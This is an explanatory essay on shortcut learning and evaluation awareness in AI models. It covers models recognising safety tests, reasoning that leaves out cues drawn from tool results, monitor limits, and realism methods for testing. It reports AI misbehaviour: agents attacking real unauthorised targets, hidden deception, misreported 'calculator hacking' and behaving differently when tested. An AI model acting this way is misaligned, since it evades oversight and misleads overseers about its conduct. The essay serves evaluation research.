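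Rajamanoharan and Nanda say they have no direct causal evidence. Situations that look like puzzles may also be the most tempting, or Gemini may write the puzzle explanation to justify what it was already going to do. Still, if the association is causal, a safety test can overstate misbehaviour as well as understate it.

A model can also mistake reality for a simulation. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* describes two reported incidents in which Claude agents attacked real, unauthorised targets on the internet during cybersecurity tests. The agents sometimes seemed to think the targets were simulated or part of the exercise, though the author doubts this was always an honest mistake.

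### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

An AI agent that reads someone's email may adjust its advice to their politics without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 15 open models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model also sees evidence of the user's political leanings. The researchers put this evidence, in identical wording, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's files. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's leanings or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

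The main measure is the share of answers that follow the preference without a stated decision to do so:

unstated following = f × (1 − v)

Here f is the share of answers that follow the preference, and v is the share of those answers whose reasoning includes an explicit decision to tailor the response. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those include such a decision, unstated following accounts for 20% of all answers.

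In all 15 models, v was lower when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a user message, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Models also followed the evidence without saying so 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came from a tool.

Every model also stated the decision less often when the evidence was raw material than when it was a summary. Yet when asked, all 11 models that the researchers checked identified the preference in the raw material more than 80% of the time. A gap of 13 to 14 points remained between summaries and raw material that the models rated as equally clear.

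Telling the models to name the source of each relevant fact narrowed the gap between user messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in user messages without saying so, which is not much of an improvement. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

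Some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the same model took no firm position without the cue, but a model's answers vary, and each question had only two sides. Suppose 50 answers match the preference in each channel, and the cue caused 40 of the matches when it was in the message but only 20 when it came from a tool. A model that always reported the cue's influence would mention it in 80% of the message matches and 40% of the tool matches. Part of the gap could therefore reflect weaker influence rather than less complete reporting.

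People could easily name every cue in this study. The study shows that a model's reasoning can leave out even an obvious influence, so reading that reasoning is a poor way to find subtle ones.

### What silence in the reasoning shows

If a model's reasoning never mentions a cue, the model may have missed it, noticed it and ignored it, or acted on it. Reading the reasoning more carefully cannot settle which. The UK AI Security Institute's figures for Anthropic's models, which *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* also reports, show how poorly mentions track recognition:

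| Model | Mentions of a possible test, unprompted | Accuracy when asked to pick out real use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 68% |

Opus 4.6 never raised the possibility but did better at the task than Opus 4.7, which raised it most often. The two columns come from different exercises, so they can only be compared roughly.

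Researchers can also find internal signs that a model recognises a test when its written output doesn't mention it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found such signs in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. These signs show that the model encodes information about being tested, but not whether that information affects its answers.

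Comparing a model's answers with and without a cue is a useful test of whether the cue affects them. The model's written reasoning can't settle this alone, because a model can mention a cue and then ignore it, and a cue can affect an answer through computations that never appear in the text. If the answers differ reliably and the reasoning doesn't mention the cue, the reasoning is incomplete, though the omission does not imply that the model is hiding something.

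Even so, written reasoning can help a monitor slightly. When Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect answers that followed a preference, seeing the reasoning raised its AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message. For cues from tools, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. OpenAI warns that models' reasoning about oversight may not stay legible in what they write.

### Whether the effect grows with capability

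A model's growing ability to recognise tests need not make its behaviour in them less representative. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, q the share of real situations it mistakes for tests, and d the change in its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test. If tests and real use are otherwise alike, then

ED = (r − q) × d

Suppose a model recognises half of all tests, never mistakes real use for a test, and misbehaves 10 percentage points less often when it recognises a test. Its misbehaviour rate is then 5 points lower in tests than in real use. If its successor recognises 90% of tests but misbehaves only 2 points less often when it does, the gap shrinks to 1.8 points.

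*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* claims that its scaling law "enables forecasting deceptive behavior in future larger models". But the law describes only detection (r and q), not d.

None of these studies shows that the effect on behaviour grows with capability. Suppressing representations of being tested raised misaligned behaviour by about 6 and 9.5 points in Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but by less than 1 point in the two newer Claude models. The effect appears to have declined, but Anthropic had also made its tests more realistic by giving Mythos Preview real tools, so there may have been less awareness to suppress. Steering affected the larger Olmo3 model less than the smaller one. Gema and colleagues found that models of every size followed cues without saying so, but they do not attribute any pattern to scale because the models also differ in family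 and training.

The closest evidence for growth comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) summarises it as showing that newer open models more often mention that they are being tested, which makes them look safer than they are. But newer models are not always more capable. Anthropic found significantly more of these mentions in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but described recent Opus and Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5.

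People who expect scale to make shortcuts rarer can point to the small changes in the newest Claude models and to X-ray networks that encode race without clearly using it. Even models with over a trillion parameters follow cues without saying so, which supports the concern that shortcuts will become harder to find. But those cues were ordinary, and the smaller models also followed cues without saying so.

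The most specific evidence here supports the view that training matters more than size. Olmo3's mentions of tests rose several-fold after it was trained on example answers, with no change in size. Anthropic also attributes Opus 4.7's hidden deception to honesty training that looked artificial, but Anthropic has not yet tested that explanation by changing the training.

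## What safeguards built on a list of cues can and cannot do

Developers use lists of cues to change training data and to edit safety tests. Augmenting or rebalancing the training data can make a model rely less on a listed cue. Editing telltale signs out of a safety test does not change the model.

### Three ways to use a list

Augmentation varies a listed cue so that it no longer predicts the answer. Peng's robot method, for example, recoloured the mug in copies of one demonstration. But every copy keeps whatever the editor did not change. If a lamp stood beside the mug in the original, it appears in every copy, so training on the copies does not teach the robot to ignore it.

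Rebalancing requires labelling the examples instead of editing them. Developers sort the examples into groups by answer and cue, then weight the groups so that they count equally. In the 100 photographs, the lamp is on the handle's side 95 times. If each of the five exceptions counts 19 times as much as each of the other photographs, the lamp is on the handle's side only half the time in the weighted set.

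A cue that nobody labelled can become more useful in the process. Suppose a window is on the handle's side in 50 of the 95 ordinary photographs and, by chance, in all five exceptions. Before rebalancing, the window agrees with the handle 55% of the time. Afterwards it agrees

½ × (50/95) + ½ × 1 ≈ 76%

of the time, because the five exceptions now carry half the weight. Labelling more cues would help, but each yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups. Ten such cues and two possible answers make 2,048 groups, and many would contain no photographs at all.

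The benefit also depends on how strong the shortcut is, so correcting one weak cue may achieve little. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several methods, with and without rebalancing. On an artificial set of digits, the methods brought no substantial gain when the shortcut's link to the answer was 85% or weaker, but clearer gains at 95%.

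Testers edit a safety test to remove signs that it is a test, such as an invented town called "Exampleville". If they remove every sign, the model should behave as it would in real use, but it can still recognise the test if they miss some. When the signs are faint and numerous, removing a few hardly reduces recognition. Testers could not tell from the test score alone whether the model had recognised the test.

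### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed what can happen when a list of cues is incomplete. They made pictures of cars that a network had to classify as urban or country models. In the training pictures, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time. They then measured how far accuracy fell when one or both cues did not match.

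The table compares ordinary training with a method that concentrates on whichever labelled group the network handles worst. The drops are in percentage points.

| Cues with labels | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Li and colleagues tested four methods for reducing reliance on cues, first with labels for the background alone and then with labels for the object alone. Labels for one cue reduced reliance on it but more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by the other. Reliance on the unlabelled cue increased in all eight experiments.

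They also found a previously unreported shortcut in ImageNet, one of the most widely used image collections. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks had learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a watermark to every test picture cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. This cue wasn't subtle, since anyone can see a watermark, but people had overlooked it.

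The evidence that repairs strengthen other shortcuts is weaker on ImageNet. When the researchers restyled training pictures to reduce reliance on texture, the watermark's effect on the carton category grew from 30 points to 36. That category has only 50 test pictures, so the increase amounts to three pictures. Most of the other increases were also small.

### When a partial list is enough

The last column of the table moves in the opposite direction from the middle ones. Accuracy on pictures with both cues unusual improved in all eight experiments, even as the unlabelled shortcut got worse. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation based on a simple linear model in which each feature votes for an answer. The training removes the votes of all listed cues, and the score for the correct answer is then

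score = s(intended) + sum of s(missing cues that agree) − sum of s(missing cues that disagree)

Here s is the strength of a feature's vote, and a missing cue is one not on the list. The model is right when the score is positive.

Suppose the handle of a mug has a strength of 3, the lamp 2, and a compression trace 4. In a photograph where only the trace is misleading, the score is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the model gets it right. If developers put the lamp on the list, the lamp no longer counts toward the score, which falls to 3 − 4 = −1, and the model gets the photograph wrong. In the worst case, where the lamp and the trace both mislead, listing the lamp raises the score from −3 to −1, though the model is still wrong. Alavi proves that lengthening the list never lowers accuracy in the worst case, although it can lower accuracy in other cases.

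A partial list is enough if the intended feature outweighs all the cues missing from it combined. If the trace's strength had been 2, listing the lamp would have left a score of at least 3 − 2 = 1 in every photograph.

This condition is harder to meet when the missing cues are faint and numerous. In one version of Alavi's model, a feature that is right with probability p has a strength of ln(p/(1 − p)). A handle that is right 99% of the time has a strength of 4.6, while a cue that is right 52% of the time has a strength of only 0.08. But 58 such cues would outweigh the handle if they were all wrong at once. Independent cues would rarely all be wrong by chance, but a change of camera might reverse many of them together.

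The way developers edit examples matters too. An automatic editor sometimes changes the mug along with the background, and the program checking its work may not notice. With one missing cue, the share of bad edits the model can tolerate is

(p − ρ) / (2p − 1)

where p is how often the handle is right and ρ is how often the missing cue is. If p is 99% and ρ is 95%, only about 4% of the edits can be bad. With a complete list, the limit is 50%. An incomplete list therefore also makes the repair more fragile.

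Alavi's proofs cover linear models with independent cues, but deep networks trained on synthetic and real images showed the predicted pattern.

### Moving a bias in a language model

A similar problem arises when developers train language models with a reward model, which scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models often give longer answers higher scores. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters and subtracted points for length. Its answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and it answered fewer factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

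They reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases of this kind and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it, though some may have succeeded. Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the language model then writes new answers that exploit whatever biases the correction left. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. They recommend training against the corrected reward, then measuring several biases in the resulting answers, such as length, confidence and flattery. This would have caught the overconfidence, but it can only detect biases that someone has thought to list.

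### Testing on real conversations

Testers can avoid listing the signs of a test by starting from real use. OpenAI's method, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described in July, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, choose one of the user's messages in each, and delete everything after it.
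2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind and count how often it occurs. This rate is the prediction for real use.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare.

The new model sees whatever cues real conversations contain, in roughly their usual proportions, whether or not anyone could name them.

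Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test (a test for behaviour such as scheming) in 0.018% of cases in real use, and in between 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of actual alignment tests. It reasoned about how someone might grade or oversee its work in 0.12% of real cases and in 62% to 76% of the tests. Both kinds of reasoning were therefore about 100 to 1,000 times as common in alignment tests as in real use. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests. In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

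However, GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in these conversations. Before a real release, the new model would continue conversations that an older model had begun. It might then be more aware of being tested, because models' judgements about tests depend on who wrote the transcript.

The method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. For GPT-5.4, however, its estimates were on average no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

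### A misbehaviour predicted 21 times too rare

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but real use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Using the older model's conversations mattered less, and would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5 in any category. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated replies with different software from the product's, and say they have since fixed this. A simulation can therefore change what the model does even when it starts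 from a real conversation.

The problem is greater for agents, whose tools read and change files, websites and other systems. The new model cannot safely act on the real systems, so another model has to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on records of OpenAI staff using the company's coding agent. When the simulating model had no help, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated sessions for the real ones only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

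Simulation still cannot reliably catch rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Old conversations also contain few requests that would test a new model's new abilities.

### Signs in the environment and signs in the task

Testers who want to study rare, dangerous situations still have to invent them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Environment-driven awareness comes from an unrealistic simulation, such as a tool that gives an obviously fake response, while task-driven awareness comes from what the model has to do.

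The UK AI Security Institute separated the two by keeping the task the same. It collected records of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a model summarise the tasks, and gave those tasks to models in a simulated version of the agent. The models then saw pairs of sessions and tried to pick out the simulated one. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The simulation had removed most of the environmental signs these models could use.

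The team then used the same simulation to give the models chances to sabotage AI safety research. All the models rated these sessions as more test-like than real sessions, and the high stakes often came up in their reasoning. Those stakes are part of what the testers want to study, like the manager's fraud in the email example.

Souly and colleagues say task-driven awareness may be unavoidable, because companies probably do not yet give models many of the tasks in which these risks arise. But they argue that it need not make a test misleading. If the same tasks came up in real use, the model would probably be just as suspicious and behave the same way. The test is misleading if such tasks are so rare in real use that the model is right to be suspicious, and the model then behaves differently when one occurs without any sign of a test.

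### Spending more computation on realism

In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues reported two ways to make invented tests more realistic (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*). They worked with Petri, a system in which an "auditor" model plays the user and supplies the tools' responses.

Their first method, critique refinement, gives the auditor several attempts at each step. The auditor drafts an action, and a copy of the model under test explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor rewrites the action, and the copy chooses the more realistic of the two versions. In the main experiment, the auditor did this twice for each of four drafts, and a knockout tournament then selected one of the four resulting versions.

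The researchers then showed each model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the test transcript half the time.

| Model | Ordinary test chosen | Refined test chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

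Refinement made the tests more convincing, but every model still picked the real transcript most of the time. The second method runs the model inside the software of a coding agent, so its instructions and tool descriptions are genuine. In coding tests, this raised the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, and combining the two methods worked best for every model.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the tasks, since these tests mostly involve unusual, high-stakes situations. To rule out this effect, Ahlqvist and colleagues began tests with the first message of 50 real coding sessions and compared each test with the original session. The best single method still stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so signs in the environment also contribute to the gap. The earlier models that Souly and colleagues tested came much closer to guessing. This may mean that newer models notice more, although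 the two studies used different simulations and transcripts.

Making a test more realistic can also move it away from its purpose, since the most realistic next step is often an ordinary one. For GPT-5.5, adherence to the test's instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the drop came from GPT-5.5's feedback, which took the test's purpose into account in only 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Tests that stayed close to their instructions still showed gains in realism.

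This method needs no human list of cues. The model's critiques can mention only signs it can describe, but its choice between two versions could also reflect other signs. Still, it can choose only between versions the auditor writes. The model also influences its own test, so it could in principle steer the auditor towards tests it can recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no reasoning about doing this.

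### Having a program find the cues

Another option is to build the list automatically. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) describes a method for text classifiers that finds possible shortcuts, checks whether the classifier uses them, and rebalances the data.

A language model first reads training examples without their answers and proposes patterns that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short computer expression that is true or false for any text. A program then runs these expressions on the training data and keeps the patterns that tend to occur with a particular answer, if the same link appears in a separate part of the data.

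The program then looks at examples where the pattern is present but suggests the wrong answer. If the classifier gives that wrong answer unusually often, the program runs a causal test. A language model rewrites the examples to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning. The program uses the original expression to check that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the meaning is the same. If the classifier becomes less likely to give the answer the pattern suggested, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that it relied on the pattern.

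They tried this on the 393,000 sentence pairs that Tu and colleagues had used to study word overlap. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical checks, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Both are small language models by present standards. One pattern had a particularly strong link to the answer, but neither model relied on it, so a correlation in the data would have been a poor guide to what the models used. Rebalancing the data with the confirmed patterns raised BERT's accuracy by up to 12.6 points on a test designed to expose the word-overlap shortcut.

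On a collection of online comments, the program's groups worked about as well as groups that people had labelled by hand. But the program missed two of the eight identity categories on the human list, "male" and "female", so automation can overlook obvious cues too.

UNMASK's candidate cues must be expressible in code, which is different from being expressible in words. A program can count list items or compare lengths more reliably than a reader can, so it can find cues that people overlook. But Ravuru and Srivastava say that UNMASK cannot detect shortcuts based on topic or style, even though people can often describe those. In one set of preference data, UNMASK rejected all 95 candidates. The researchers could not tell whether the data had no such shortcuts or had some that UNMASK's expressions could not capture.

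In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) look for shortcuts without describing them in words or code. They collect images from different categories that a classifier puts in the same category, such as waterbirds and the landbirds it mistakes for them. They look for directions in the classifier's internal activity that these images share and that lead to the same answer, then retrain the final layer so that these directions no longer predict the correct category. In principle, this can weaken a shortcut based on a few pixel values that nobody could describe.

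But the method depends on mistakes, so it needs varied images that the classifier has not seen. If the lamp is on the handle's side in all of them, the classifier will make no mistakes that reveal its reliance on the lamp. A landbird may also share real features with a waterbird, and removing those features could damage the intended concept. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) raises a similar concern, that automatic signals of bias may partly reflect ordinary difficulty or noise.

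Alavi shows that a program that edits one cue at a time and fixes the one with the largest effect will find the strongest shortcuts first. If it stops once no single edit changes an answer, it can miss shortcuts that are harmful only together. Suppose the handle has a strength of 3, two cues missing from the list have strengths of 2 each, and all three normally agree. Reversing one of the missing cues lowers the score from 7 to 3, so the answer stays the same. Reversing both lowers the score to −1, which changes the answer.

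### Varying whole conditions

Training data alone cannot show which cues are shortcuts, as in the stars and moons example. Alavi notes that this limit applies to any method, so the extra information has to come from elsewhere, such as a person's judgement or data collected under different conditions.

Broad randomisation takes the second approach. Developers still make a list, but of conditions to vary rather than cues to ignore. Changing one condition, such as the kitchen a robot works in, can disrupt many cues at once. Developers can also keep one kitchen out of training and test the robot there. If it performed worse, they would know something was wrong, even if nobody knew which cue was responsible.

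General-purpose alterations are a less reliable substitute because they do not necessarily weaken the cues that matter. Li and colleagues tried CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture over another. It reduced the drop for unusual objects from 11.2 points to 4.8, but increased the drop for unusual backgrounds from 15.3 to 45.0. A different technique that discourages overly confident outputs reduced both drops, and roughly halved the drop when both cues were unusual.

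Diverse training data also helps only partly. When Li and colleagues added watermarks to the test pictures, a large CLIP model trained on 2 billion web images lost only 3.6 points of accuracy, while the standard network trained on ImageNet lost 26.7. But the watermark still raised the CLIP model's accuracy on cartons by 16 points, and its web data also contains watermarked cartons. Several other models trained on very large collections relied less on the watermark but more on backgrounds than a conventional model with the same design.

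### What survives under each view

If larger models rely less on shortcuts, short lists of cues remain useful for training. A model that gives more weight to the intended feature can tolerate more cues missing from the list, so developers could concentrate augmentation and rebalancing on the strongest ones. Lists of signs that reveal a test would not become more useful in the same way, because recognising a test is an ability, and a model that had learned exactly what a mug is could still be very good at recognising tests. Testers would still need real conversations or realistic simulations.

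If scale makes shortcuts subtler, augmentation and rebalancing still work for the cues they target, but success on those cues is weak evidence about the rest. Methods that vary whole conditions remain more effective, as does searching a model's internal activity, provided that the data include cases where the hidden cue fails. UNMASK would help only with cues that code can express. Replaying real conversations would still work for common behaviour, because it preserves cues without anyone having to name them, but tests of rare and dangerous tasks would have no comparable safeguard.

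If training matters more than size, rebalancing and broad randomisation should work for models of any size, but developers would have to recheck their lists of cues whenever they changed the training. BERT and RoBERTa are similar in size and learned from the same sentence pairs, but their earlier training differed, and so did the shortcuts they used. Penalties on a single bias would need particular care because they change what training rewards. If Opus 4.7 learned to be honest mainly in situations that looked artificial, as Anthropic suspects, making its training environments more realistic might do more good than making its tests harder to recognise.
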